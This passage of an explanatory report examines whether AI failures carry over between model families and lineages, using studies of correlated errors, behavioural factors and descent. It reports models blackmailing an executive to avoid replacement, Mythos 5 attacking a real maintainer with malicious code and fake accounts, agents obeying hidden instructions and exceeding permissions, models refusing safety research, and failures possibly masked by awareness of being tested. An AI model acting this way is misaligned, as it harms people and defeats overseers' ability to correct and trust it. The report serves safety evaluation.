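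Models that explain their choices in similar ways can still choose differently. The explanations from Anthropic's two small Haiku models clustered with those from its other models, but the Haiku models cooperated only about 40% of the time. Their difference from the larger models is hard to interpret, because the larger models played only against fixed strategies, once per combination, while the small ones also played against other models.

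Affonso also sorted the models into types by how they responded to the other player's previous move.

| | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | Strict reciprocator |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | Strict reciprocator |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | Grudge-holder |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | Grudge-holder |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | Unconditional defector |
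| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | None of these three |

GPT-5 Nano is clearly different from the four models above it. But the line between reciprocators and grudge-holders looks arbitrary. Grudge-holders are supposed to forgive less, yet Gemini 3 Pro, a grudge-holder, forgave more often than GPT-4.1, a reciprocator. Llama 3.3 cooperated more after a betrayal, so it needed its own type.

An average cooperation rate can also hide when a model defects. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated about 56% of the time overall. In ten-round games, it cooperated in more than half of cases until the ninth round, then always defected in the tenth, when the other player could no longer retaliate. Gemini 3.1 Pro also always defected in the last round, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time. Here the model family did predict a specific way of failing.

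### What a factor is

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, looked for dimensions instead of types. They collected 345,667 public records of agents at work and analysed 27,803 of them, covering 80 models. From each record they calculated 318 features, such as how often the agent made a plan just after checking its work, or how often it wrote "we". They subtracted the estimated effects of the task and of the software that ran the model. They then kept the 79 features that met three conditions: a model showed the feature consistently, the differences between models held across tasks, and those differences were large enough to matter.

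They summarised these features using *factor analysis*. A factor is an unobserved quantity that would explain why several measurements rise and fall together. Pupils who are good at algebra are usually good at geometry as well, for example, and a factor called "mathematical ability" would account for this. With two factors, each measurement z for a given model is

z = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + e

Here f₁ and f₂ are the model's scores on the factors, and e is the part of the measurement that the factors don't explain. The numbers a₁ and a₂, called *loadings*, show how strongly the measurement depends on each factor.

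We can predict the correlation between two measurements by multiplying their loadings on each factor and adding the results. Planning just after an evaluation has loadings of 0.90 and 0.35, and planning just after a reflection has loadings of 0.88 and 0.27. The expected correlation is therefore 0.90 × 0.88 + 0.35 × 0.27, or about 0.89, so either habit should be a good predictor of the other.

Zhao and colleagues found two factors in what agents do and four in how they write. *Planful* agents keep stating what they will do next, and *deliberate* ones analyse what they have seen before acting. The writing factors are *talkative*, *responsible*, *energetic* and *absolutist*. A "responsible" model writes words like "we", "you" and "please", but it is not necessarily reliable.

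The two factors for actions explain 78% of the variation in the 31 features they summarise. Many of those features overlap, which inflates the figure. For instance, the shares of planning in the early, middle and late parts of a task count as three separate features. Still, both factors reappeared in all 12 reruns of the analysis, each of which left out one kind of task. The absolutist factor disappeared in one rerun.

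A bigger problem is that a language model labelled the agents' actions, and it often disagreed with a human who labelled 56 of the same steps. Agreement beyond chance (kappa) was only 0.30 overall, 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning. The factors for actions depend mostly on the planning and reasoning labels.

Factor analysis produces dimensions even if the models fall into distinct types, so we also have to look at how the scores are spread. On the planful factor, GPT-5.1 scores far below the rest, but no two neighbouring scores among the other models are more than 0.3 standard deviations apart. We would expect this spread from a continuous dimension like height, at least judging by this factor alone.

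Knowing a model's family still helps somewhat in predicting its planfulness, since 15 of the 18 OpenAI models scored below average. But the newest two, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, scored 0.71 and 0.86 standard deviations above average, so a prediction based on the family's earlier models would have been wrong for both.

Individual scores can be unreliable too. Claude Opus 4.5 seems to appear twice in the results, once with a date in its name and once without, and its absolutist scores are −0.66 and 2.38. Giving models personality questionnaires is no substitute for observing their behavior, however, because their answers were almost unrelated to their scores. The correlation between a model describing itself as extraverted and writing energetically was 0.07.

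### Descent

A product family is only a rough guide to which models were built from which. In *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's actual ancestry helps predict its performance. They used 2,934 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and often record which ones they started from.

Their main method assigns a list of numbers to each model and to each benchmark question, and uses the two lists to estimate the chance that the model answers the question correctly. It chooses the numbers to fit the known results, but with a penalty:

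½ Σ A(u, v) · ‖m(u) − m(v)‖²

In this formula, m(u) is the list for model u. A(u, v) is 1 if a developer made one of the two models from the other, by fine-tuning it or merging it with a third, and 0 otherwise. The penalty keeps the lists for two such models close, so results for one also inform the estimate for the other.

The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual scores for models that Tamura and colleagues held back for testing.

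| Method | 18 descendants of Qwen2.5-7B | 200 varied models |
|---|---|---|
| Main method, with ancestry | 0.719 | 0.579 |
| Average of close relatives' results | 0.367 | 0.523 |
| Architecture, size and type, without ancestry | 0.460 | 0.256 |

The second column is the better evidence, because a correlation of 0.719 among only 18 models could easily reflect a true value from about 0.4 to 0.9. Among the 200 models, averaging the results of close relatives worked about twice as well as a method that used each model's architecture and size. Knowing which models a system comes from seems to help more than knowing its general type. The main method did better still, but it also used similarities between questions, which may account for some of its advantage.

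Descent may predict some abilities better than others. Among the Qwen descendants, averaging over relatives predicted multi-step reasoning fairly well (a correlation of 0.612) but hardly predicted instruction-following (0.175). Tamura and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning changes instruction-following a lot and leaves complex reasoning closer to the parent's. This is plausible because developers often fine-tune models to follow instructions better. But the difference almost disappeared among the 200 varied models, where the correlations were 0.379 and 0.373.

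Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, inferred descent from behaviour. They gave 600 prompts to 305 open models, converted each model's answers into numbers, and compressed those into a short list that they call the model's DNA. They tested the DNA on 83 documented pairs of related models and 83 random pairs. It ranked a related pair above a random one at least about 98% of the time, depending on how they converted the answers. Guessing that models from the same organisation are related scored 61%. The DNA worked about as well when the prompts were strings of random words.

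This test is easier than it sounds because two random models out of 305 will usually differ in developer, size and age. The task is therefore mostly to tell related models from unrelated ones, rather than close relatives from more distant ones. Wu and colleagues also used DNA to suggest undocumented ancestors. The developers of Vicuna 7B and Orca 2 13B said they had started from Llama but didn't say which version. Vicuna's DNA fell among the base Llama models and Orca 2's among the Llama chat models. These are good leads, though similar training could make two models alike even if neither came from the other.

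Light fine-tuning doesn't erase the signs of a model's ancestry. When Wu and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model on 10,000 mathematics problems, most of the pattern in its DNA remained. Heavier training may erase that pattern, as Nvidia's Nemotron suggests. An evaluator therefore needs to know both a model's ancestor and how much training separates the two.

### Types, dimensions or trees

Wu and colleagues used an algorithm to arrange their models in a tree. The tree roughly follows the order of release, with Llama 2 leading to Llama 3, though they gave the algorithm no dates. This match with the dates is evidence of descent, but the existence of a tree is not, because the algorithm will produce one from any set of distances.

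Qiao and colleagues tested more directly whether the distances on their map fit a tree. Any four models a, b, c and d can be split into two pairs in three ways, giving three sums of distances: ab + cd, ac + bd and ad + bc. If the distances are path lengths along a tree, the two largest sums are equal. On the map, half the difference between the two largest sums averaged only 1.5% of the greatest distance. But GPT-2 and one other outlier increase the greatest distance, which lowers that percentage. Models that were all equally far apart would also pass the test perfectly, despite having no family structure.

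A strict tree also can't show how developers make many of these models, because a merged model has at least two parents. Of the 143 Qwen descendants that Tamura and colleagues studied, 81 were merged. A network in which branches can rejoin would be more accurate.

Such a network fits best for benchmark performance and for working out which model a product comes from. Planning and writing style look more like dimensions, along which a developer can move a model a long way between releases. Cooperation also varies by degree, but an evaluator needs the whole pattern of play, not just the average. Discrete types have the least support. Families form neighbourhoods, but the one clear division into blocks that anyone tried didn't match the families, and some of Affonso's types overlap.

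None of these studies compares the three arrangements on the same property. Researchers could do so by picking one failure, such as leaving a sandbox, and forecasting whether each of the next 50 models will show it, first from the family name, then from scores on a few dimensions, and then from the nearest documented ancestor. They could then score the forecasts in bits, as with schemes A and B. The ranking of the three arrangements could well differ from the one for benchmark scores, because developers try to train known failures away.

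## Whether a failure found in one system carries over to others of its type

When evaluators find a failure in one model, they have to decide which other models to check for it. Nearly all language models may have it, perhaps because they learned from similar text. It may instead be limited to models with related weights, or to a single version because of something the developer did in the last round of training. To find out, evaluators can run the same test on other developers' models, on models descended from the same weights, and on the versions just before and after. In 2025 and 2026, researchers made each of these comparisons for some failure, but rarely all three for the same one.

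### Wrong answers in common

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. They excluded questions that either model got right because two good models agree on most questions by both being right. The Helm leaderboard has answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options, so two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The average pair agreed 60% of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the average pair agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

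Random picking is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose that 80% of the models that err choose one wrong option and 10% choose each of the other two. Two models that both err would then agree 66% of the time (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²), even if they chose independently. So the 60% agreement rate doesn't prove that the models share a hidden defect. But if we use one model to catch another's mistakes, it hardly matters why they give the same wrong answer.

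Kim and colleagues also estimated which pairs agree more than average. The table gives the increase in percentage points.

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| Same architecture | 7.6 | Not estimated |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 | 13.5 |

On Helm, accuracy matters about six times as much as the company for how many mistakes two models share. On Hugging Face, the company and the architecture each matter slightly more than accuracy, possibly because so many of the models there are derived from a few popular ones. On both, two accurate models from different companies tend to share more mistakes than two weak ones do.

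Part of that trend may be an artefact. If the answer key is wrong, accurate models will agree on the correct answer and be counted as making the same mistake. Models also stop missing easy questions as they improve, so their remaining errors are on questions that are ambiguous or unusually misleading.

A Google model called text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no public link between the two. A common origin would explain this, and might also explain why the later Palmyra X5 answers so much like a Qwen model, but nobody seems to have confirmed one.

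Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for accuracy in a different way. Their measure, CAPA, has the same form as kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance that researchers use for human raters:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent, they would both be right on 64% of the questions and both wrong on 4%, and they would pick the same wrong answer in a third of the cases where both were wrong. They would therefore agree by chance on about 65% of the questions. If they actually agree on 85%, κ is 0.57. The full version of κ uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so two models that narrowly prefer different options don't count as disagreeing completely.

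By this measure too, mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. Goel and colleagues also had nine models mark the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy, probably because a judge can't recognise a mistake it would make itself.

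Shared failures matter for safety because developers increasingly use models to monitor other models. A monitor may miss failures it shares with the model it checks, even if the two come from different companies.

Shared errors also affect people who seem to have many chances. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for similar jobs. If the firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these people may have been unsuited to the jobs, so every rejection may not have been a mistake.

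A few failures seem nearly universal, at least among the models tested. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reports that o4-mini, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Phi-4-mini all failed on questions with an impossible premise. The strongest reasoning model, o4-mini, did no better than GPT-4o-mini. But these models recognised other types of unanswerable question more often, so even this failure needs to be described narrowly.

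### Forecasts that go wrong together

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from the website Metaculus. A model's error is its forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The errors of GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of 0.82, those of GPT-4o and Gemini 0.75, and those of Claude and Gemini 0.74. Spiro concludes that the three are in effect a single oracle with some noise.

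That conclusion seems too strong, because every forecaster's error is measured against the same outcome. If an unlikely event happens, even excellent forecasters will all be wrong in the same direction. The average squared error was 0.084 for the human forecasters on Metaculus and between 0.16 and 0.18 for the models. If the humans' errors were pure bad luck, and the models had the same bad luck plus mistakes unrelated to each other, the luck alone would give the models' errors a correlation of roughly 0.5. The correlation from luck might be higher, because the human forecasters could follow the news while the models saw only the question and its background.

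The remaining gap between 0.5 and the average of 0.77 may well reflect mistakes the models share. All three overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is simpler evidence of shared mistakes. An average of the three forecasts would therefore still be too high. These models are fairly old, though, and newer ones may not have the same bias.

### How much a family name tells us

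A company that gets a second opinion from a different family of AI models may still get similar errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tested models that check facts. A Gemma judge and the larger of two Qwen judges made more similar errors than the two Qwen judges did, and adding a Gemma auditor didn't reduce the share of wrong verdicts. Replacing a judge with a team whose errors were different did help, by 10 points where the errors were least alike and 3 points where they were most alike, though the study had only six teams.

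*CritICL* (2026) seems to find the opposite. It compares how often small and large models make each type of mistake, and finds that the ranking of the most common types is roughly the same within a family but differs much more between families. Both results could be right, because two Qwen models may be prone to the same types of mistake and still make them on different questions. Knowing a model's family would then help an evaluator decide what to test for, but not which of the model's answers to distrust.

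Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, call labels for developer and architecture weak proxies for independence. They base that remark on the two studies of shared errors from 2025, not on a new test of the labels. Their own contribution is a way to predict shared errors without any labels, by compressing the models' ordinary writing. If C(x) is the size of text x after compression, the distance between texts x and y is

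(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

For example, if two answers each compress to 1,000 bytes and compress to 1,600 bytes together, the distance is 0.6. If they share many patterns and compress to 1,100 bytes together, the distance is 0.1. Tieman and Markou collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models. They then removed the part of the distance that depended only on which characters the answers contained, not on their order.

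This adjusted distance helped predict which models would give the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. Agreement on wrong answers, corrected for chance, was 0.167 for the pairs of models that wrote most alike and 0.086 for those that wrote least alike. Measuring how similar the answers were in meaning didn't help, as agreement was 0.141 for the most similar pairs and 0.139 for the least similar.

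Tieman and Markou improved on the random baseline by allowing for tempting wrong answers. They didn't allow for some questions being harder than others, which may be why even the least similar pairs agreed more than chance would predict. But difficulty can't easily explain the differences between pairs, since all the models were tested on the same benchmarks. Choosing the least similar models might halve the excess of shared errors but wouldn't eliminate it, and nobody has yet shown that a team chosen this way works better.

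### The same temptation for different models

Two models can give the same wrong answers to exam questions and still differ in whether they will deceive or harm someone. After Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in pre-release tests, Anthropic researchers checked whether other companies' models would do the same. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues put models in charge of email at a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and was about to replace the model. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

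The blackmail clearly carried over from one company's models to another's, since five companies had trained these models. But one model's rate did not reliably predict the rate of another from the same company. OpenAI's o4-mini blackmailed the executive in only 1% of runs, in a version of the scenario that the researchers adapted because the model had misunderstood the original. They also designed the scenario to leave few alternatives to blackmail, so the high rates don't measure how often any of these models would blackmail someone in ordinary use.

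In *Beyond Benchmark Islands*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 13 agents the same 100 scenarios in a simulated office. Twenty scenarios tested whether an agent would follow malicious instructions hidden in a document or in a tool's output. Another 22 tested whether an agent would exceed its permissions, for instance by sending confidential data to someone who claimed to be an auditor. The overall score weights each failure by its severity, and an agent that failed everything would score 100%.

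| | Followed hidden instructions | Exceeded permissions | Overall failure score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 45% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0% | 86% | 41% |
| Mistral-Large-2 | 20% | 36% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 5% | 73% | 40% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 40% | 86% | 43% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5% | 77% | 37% |
| GLM-4.7 | 5% | 82% | 33% |
| GLM-5 | 10% | 32% | 15% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0% | 91% | 46% |
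| Qwen3-Next-80B | 55% | 86% | 59% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 40% | 64% | 42% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 45% | 73% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 40% | 82% | 49% |

Ten of the 13 agents exceeded their permissions in most of the relevant scenarios, so an evaluator who had seen this failure in two or three of them would have been right to expect it in the next. Following hidden instructions was less common. Seven agents did it in at most 10% of the relevant scenarios, and five did it in 40% or more. Models from the same family could differ, as Qwen3-32B never did it and Qwen3-Next-80B did it more than half the time.

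An agent's family did little to predict its overall score. The table includes six pairs of agents from the same family. Among these 12 agents, scores differed by 12 percentage points on average within a pair, and by 14 between agents from different families. Six pairs are too few to show that families never matter, but an evaluator who tested one agent in a pair would still have had to test the other.

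### The attack on a software maintainer

In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real, unrelated software project. It also created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI had given Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated company network, with access to the real internet and without the usual safeguards against misuse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the exercise in nine of 43 runs.

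AISI counted 17 unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (The Hacker News, 2026) notes that these are counts, not rates. AISI did not establish that it had tested the two models under matching conditions, and a single Mythos 5 agent took most of the 17 actions.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, therefore ran a controlled comparison at AISI. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary, so the researchers took a summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Each model then either continued the task, with another program simulating the internet, or answered direct questions about the target.

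After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 runs. So we can't infer what Mythos 5 will do from what it says when asked.

The same gap between answers and actions appeared in other models. Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often attacked in circumstances where they said attacking would harm real people. Of the seven models compared, only Opus 5.5 never attacked. The failure occurred in models from at least two developers and several generations, though it was worst in Mythos 5. Mythos 5 also gave the largest number of bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, it inferred from a settings file for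 an AI coding assistant that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such assistants too.

These results may exaggerate how readily the other models would behave this way on their own, because each took over a plan that Mythos 5 had already made. Anthropic ran its own replays from a point in the same record. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Perhaps many models will continue an attack that is already under way, but few will start one. If so, whether the failure carries over depends on whether we mean starting an attack or continuing one.

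It is also unclear why Opus 5.5 did better than its predecessors. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between AISI and Anthropic over whether newer models improved because of better training or because they more often realise they are being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues think this awareness may explain part of the improvement, since Opus 5.5 more often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test. They left GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it suspected a simulation too often for the results to be informative.

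This effect could be large. Suppose a model attacks in half of the runs where it suspects nothing and in none of the runs where it suspects a test. If it suspects a test 10% of the time, evaluators will see it attack in 45% of runs. If its successor suspects a test 90% of the time but is otherwise identical, they will see attacks in only 5%. The failure would seem to have almost disappeared, yet both models would be equally dangerous when they suspected nothing. Successive Mythos models went outside their sandbox less and less often, but that decline could also reflect growing suspicion of tests rather than safer behavior.

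Some tendencies seem to persist from one model to the next even when failure rates change. Anthropic found two recurring problems in a separate analysis, published in September 2026, of several incidents involving Claude models. The models tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to take harmful actions to complete a task. Anthropic had already described milder forms of both problems in its reports on earlier models. An evaluator could reasonably have predicted that the next Claude model would have them to some degree, but not how severe they would be.

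Other failures may be confined to a few versions. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models for sabotage of AI safety research and confirmed no sabotage by any of them. But two models of the same generation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused to do the research.

### Traits that pass only between related models

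Lineage matters most clearly when one model is trained on another's output, a common practice. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls, then had it write lists of numbers. They discarded anything that wasn't a plain list and trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards, although the training data contained only numbers.

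Harmful traits can pass in the same way. The researchers trained a GPT-4.1 model on insecure code, which made it misbehave, and again had it write lists of numbers. This time they also removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. A copy of GPT-4.1 trained on the filtered lists gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of a set of ordinary questions, while the original model gave none.

The traits generally didn't pass between models with different starting weights, such as GPT-4.1 nano and a Qwen model. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly share their starting weights, could pass traits to each other. This is good evidence that the numbers don't encode the traits in a way any model could learn, since a Qwen model should then have picked them up too.

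A short calculation shows why the starting weights matter. Suppose a "teacher" model differs from the original by a small change t in its weights. Let J be the matrix that describes how small changes in the original's weights affect its outputs on the training prompts. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original's by about Jt. If a "student" starts from the original weights and takes one small step of training to match the teacher's outputs, its weights change by about

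s = ηJᵀJt

where η is the size of the step. To see whether the student moves towards the teacher, we multiply the two changes together:

s · t = η‖Jt‖² ≥ 0

The result can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. A student with different starting weights has a different J, and the two changes may point in unrelated directions. The calculation covers only one small step and doesn't predict how far the student will move or which traits it will acquire. The experiments are needed to show that the effect persists through ordinary training.

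If developers find a harmful trait in a model, they should also check any model that shares its starting weights and was trained on its output, even if they filtered that output carefully. A model that shares the starting weights but never trained on that output may not have the trait.

### Whether a remedy carries over too

If a failure has the same cause in many models, a safeguard designed for one of them may work for the others. Qi and colleagues tested this on a single small model, Qwen3-8B, which failed four of 24 scenarios. In response, they designed two safeguards, one of which labels everything a tool returns as untrusted data and tells the agent not to follow instructions in it. The other blocks risky actions, such as sending messages or changing protected files, as a person would if asked to approve them. With both in place, Qwen3-8B failed one scenario.

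They then added the same safeguards to the 13 agents in the table without adjusting them for any model. All 13 improved on the 100 scenarios. The overall failure score fell from 48% to 0% for GPT-oss-120B, from 41% to 12% for Llama-3.1-70B and from 49% to 21% for DeepSeek-V3.2. This is encouraging because the researchers designed the safeguards without having looked at how these models failed. However, all the scenarios used the same simulated office and five tools, so the safeguards may work less well elsewhere.

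Qwen3-32B hardly improved, going from 46% to 44%. Qi and colleagues explain that most of its failures came from users directly asking it to disclose data or to discriminate, which the label on tool output doesn't address. This can't be the whole explanation, because the safeguards removed most of Llama-3.1-70B's failures. Like Qwen3-32B, that model never followed hidden instructions and failed mainly on permissions and on discriminatory or manipulative requests. The agents also received a different system prompt along with the safeguards, and Qwen3-32B may have responded less to it than the others did. Researchers could check this by testing the prompt and each safeguard separately.

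The exception, Qwen3-32B, belongs to the same family and generation as the model for which Qi and colleagues designed the safeguards, yet it benefited less from them than any agent from another company did. Whatever the reason, we would not have predicted this from the family name.

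## Which safety claims a type can support, and on what evidence

A system's type can be enough evidence for a weak claim but far too little for a strong one. Qwen3-32B belongs to the same family as Qwen3-8B, which made it reasonable to try the smaller model's safeguards on it, but not to promise a customer that they would work.

### Five claims, from weakest to strongest

The table sorts claims about a type of system and a failure Y. All the examples are hypothetical.

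| Claim | Example | Evidence needed | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| This type deserves testing for Y | Evaluators should check whether voice assistants that can shop obey television adverts | A plausible cause, or Y in a similar system | Good reason to think Y is too rare or harmless to be worth a test |
| Some members can fail in way Y | Some translation models drop the word "not" | One confirmed case | Proof that the case was a mistake, with no other cases |
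| Members fail at about this rate | Meeting summarisers credit a remark to the wrong person in about 3% of summaries | A representative sample of members and of uses | A new sample with a clearly different rate |
| No member fails in way Y | No homework tutor reveals the answer key | Thorough tests of every member; a sample can only limit the rate | One confirmed case |
| Members cannot fail in way Y if stated assumptions hold | A spreadsheet assistant with read-only access cannot change the figures if the operating system enforces its permissions | A valid argument, and a check that each member meets the assumptions | A gap in the argument; a false assumption makes the claim useless |

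The first claim needs little evidence because being wrong costs only the price of a test. Suppose a test costs €10,000 and catches the failure 80% of the time, and an uncaught failure would cost €1 million. Testing is then worthwhile if the chance that the system has the failure is above 1.25%. In the earlier example of scheme A, 36% of one class invented sources and 4% of the other did, so both classes are worth testing. Evaluators can use the classes to decide which systems to test first, but the lower rate doesn't justify skipping the test.

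One case establishes the second claim once someone has checked that the system belonged to the type and that the test showed Y. The claim should also state the circumstances. For example, several companies' models can blackmail an executive when a scenario leaves them few alternatives, but this doesn't show that they can do so in ordinary office work.

A claim about a rate has to specify what the rate measures. The average rate is 5% if one tutor in 20 always reveals the answers and the rest never do, but also if every tutor reveals the answers to one pupil in 20. A school can avoid the first problem by choosing a different tutor, but not the second. An average can also be far from every individual rate. The five Claude models in Anthropic's sandbox test went outside the sandbox in 14% of scenarios on average, but none had a rate between 6% and 20%.

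The last claim can be the strongest, but only for systems that meet its assumptions. The theorem about the "Scientist AI" design is a claim of this kind, and its assumptions are very hard to check. Simpler claims of this kind are common in *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies of such arguments and related work. It includes the example that a system with no external network access cannot leak sensitive data. This is sound for leaks over the network, but a person could still copy the system's output and send it to someone.

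Lee and colleagues also treat the argument that a model's own trained refusals prevent unsafe actions as a deduction. This seems wrong, because their example cites refusals "across tested scenarios", and such tests alone can support a claim that the failure rate is low but not that failure is impossible.

### The cost of claiming that no member fails

Suppose evaluators test 20 models of some type and none shows a particular failure. If a share p of all such models have the failure, the chance of drawing 20 without it is (1 − p)²⁰. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 14%, so the evaluators can say with 95% confidence only that no more than about 14% of models of this type have the failure. To lower that limit to 1%, they would need to test 299 models and find the failure in none of them.

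This calculation assumes that the models are independent draws, but models from the same lineage often fail together. Statisticians allow for this with an *effective sample size*, the number of independent observations that would be equally informative:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here n is the number of models tested, m is the number from each lineage, and r is the correlation between models of the same lineage. Suppose the 20 models come from four lineages of five, with a correlation of 0.6. Then the divisor is 3.4, the 20 models count as about six independent models, and the 95% limit rises to about 40%.

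The formula is exact for the variability of an average, but only approximate for the chance of seeing no failures, which also depends on how the models in a lineage come to be alike. Suppose the five models in each lineage have a 60% chance of sharing a single outcome, and otherwise have independent outcomes. The correlation is again 0.6, but an exact calculation gives a limit of about 31%. If the models in each lineage always matched, the 20 models would count as only four independent models, and the limit would be 53%.

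Testing more relatives of the same models hardly helps. Models from one lineage together count for no more than 1/r independent models, or about 1.7 in this example, however many evaluators test. Testing another thousand descendants of the same four ancestors would lower the limit only from about 40% to 36%. Testing 20 models from 20 unrelated lineages instead would lower it to 14%.

Even a small correlation between responses to the same prompt matters if there are many responses per prompt. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery in Google's Gemini models, collected 8,830 responses by reusing 350 prompts with eight versions of the models and three sets of guardrails. Responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.171. With about 25 responses per prompt, the 8,830 are equivalent to about 1,716 independent responses, and the published margins of error should be about 2.3 times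 as wide. The differences between generations of Gemini remained in a test that allowed for the repeated prompts. However, all the responses came from the Gemini family, so even thousands more would be weak evidence about other companies' models.

The correlation is also difficult to estimate. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates that five language models' judgments of software packages were worth about 1.6 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.52 by the formula above. But the paper compares the spread of the models' votes with the spread expected if every package were equally likely to get a "yes". Models can also agree because some packages really do contain cryptography, so the correlation estimate probably exaggerates how often they make the same mistakes.

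Even for a single model, the number of test runs limits what a clean record can show. A test of 100 runs will miss a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs about 90% of the time. If people used the model a million times a day, it would fail about 1,000 times a day.

### When two sound findings don't join up

Most safety arguments have several steps. A law firm might reason that a certain type of tool writes good drafts and that lawyers catch most of the remaining mistakes, so the finished memos are reliable. Reynolds's *non-composition principle* is that two inferences can each be well supported without supporting the conclusion people draw by combining them. The vendors whose legal research tools hallucinated on more than 17% of queries made this kind of mistake, because they had no evidence that retrieval kept the answers accurate.

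Reynolds proposes a *projectibility audit* that checks each join in two stages. In the first stage, an evaluator compares where one inference ends with where the next begins, in five respects:

- the object tested
- the population of cases
- the conditions
- the outcome
- the period

One study may test a language model on exam questions, while another tests a complete product on clients' requests. Both may call these "legal tasks", but they test different things, and connecting their results requires further evidence.

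In the second stage, the evaluator asks whether the inference still holds when all five match. Suppose two systems each draft 1,000 memos. The system with the higher benchmark score produces 100 defective drafts and the other 400. Lawyers review all the drafts and catch 90% of the 500 defective ones. It seems to follow that 10 defective memos remain from the higher-scoring system and 40 from the other.

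But the better-scoring system's defects may be mostly omissions of relevant cases, which are hard to notice, while the other's are mostly invented citations, which are easy to check. If the lawyers catch 60 of the first system's 100 defects and 390 of the second's 400, they still catch 90% overall. Yet 40 defective memos remain from the better-scoring system and only 10 from the other. A firm that combined the two studies would therefore choose the wrong system, even though both studies were accurate.

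In symbols, let B be a system's benchmark score, D the state of the draft and Z the state of the final memo. The firm needs

P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D, B) · P(D | B)

where the sum covers each possible state of the draft. The study of the lawyers gives only P(Z | D), an average over both systems. The firm can use it in place of P(Z | D, B) if, once we know the state of the draft, the score tells us nothing more about whether the review will succeed. In the example it does.

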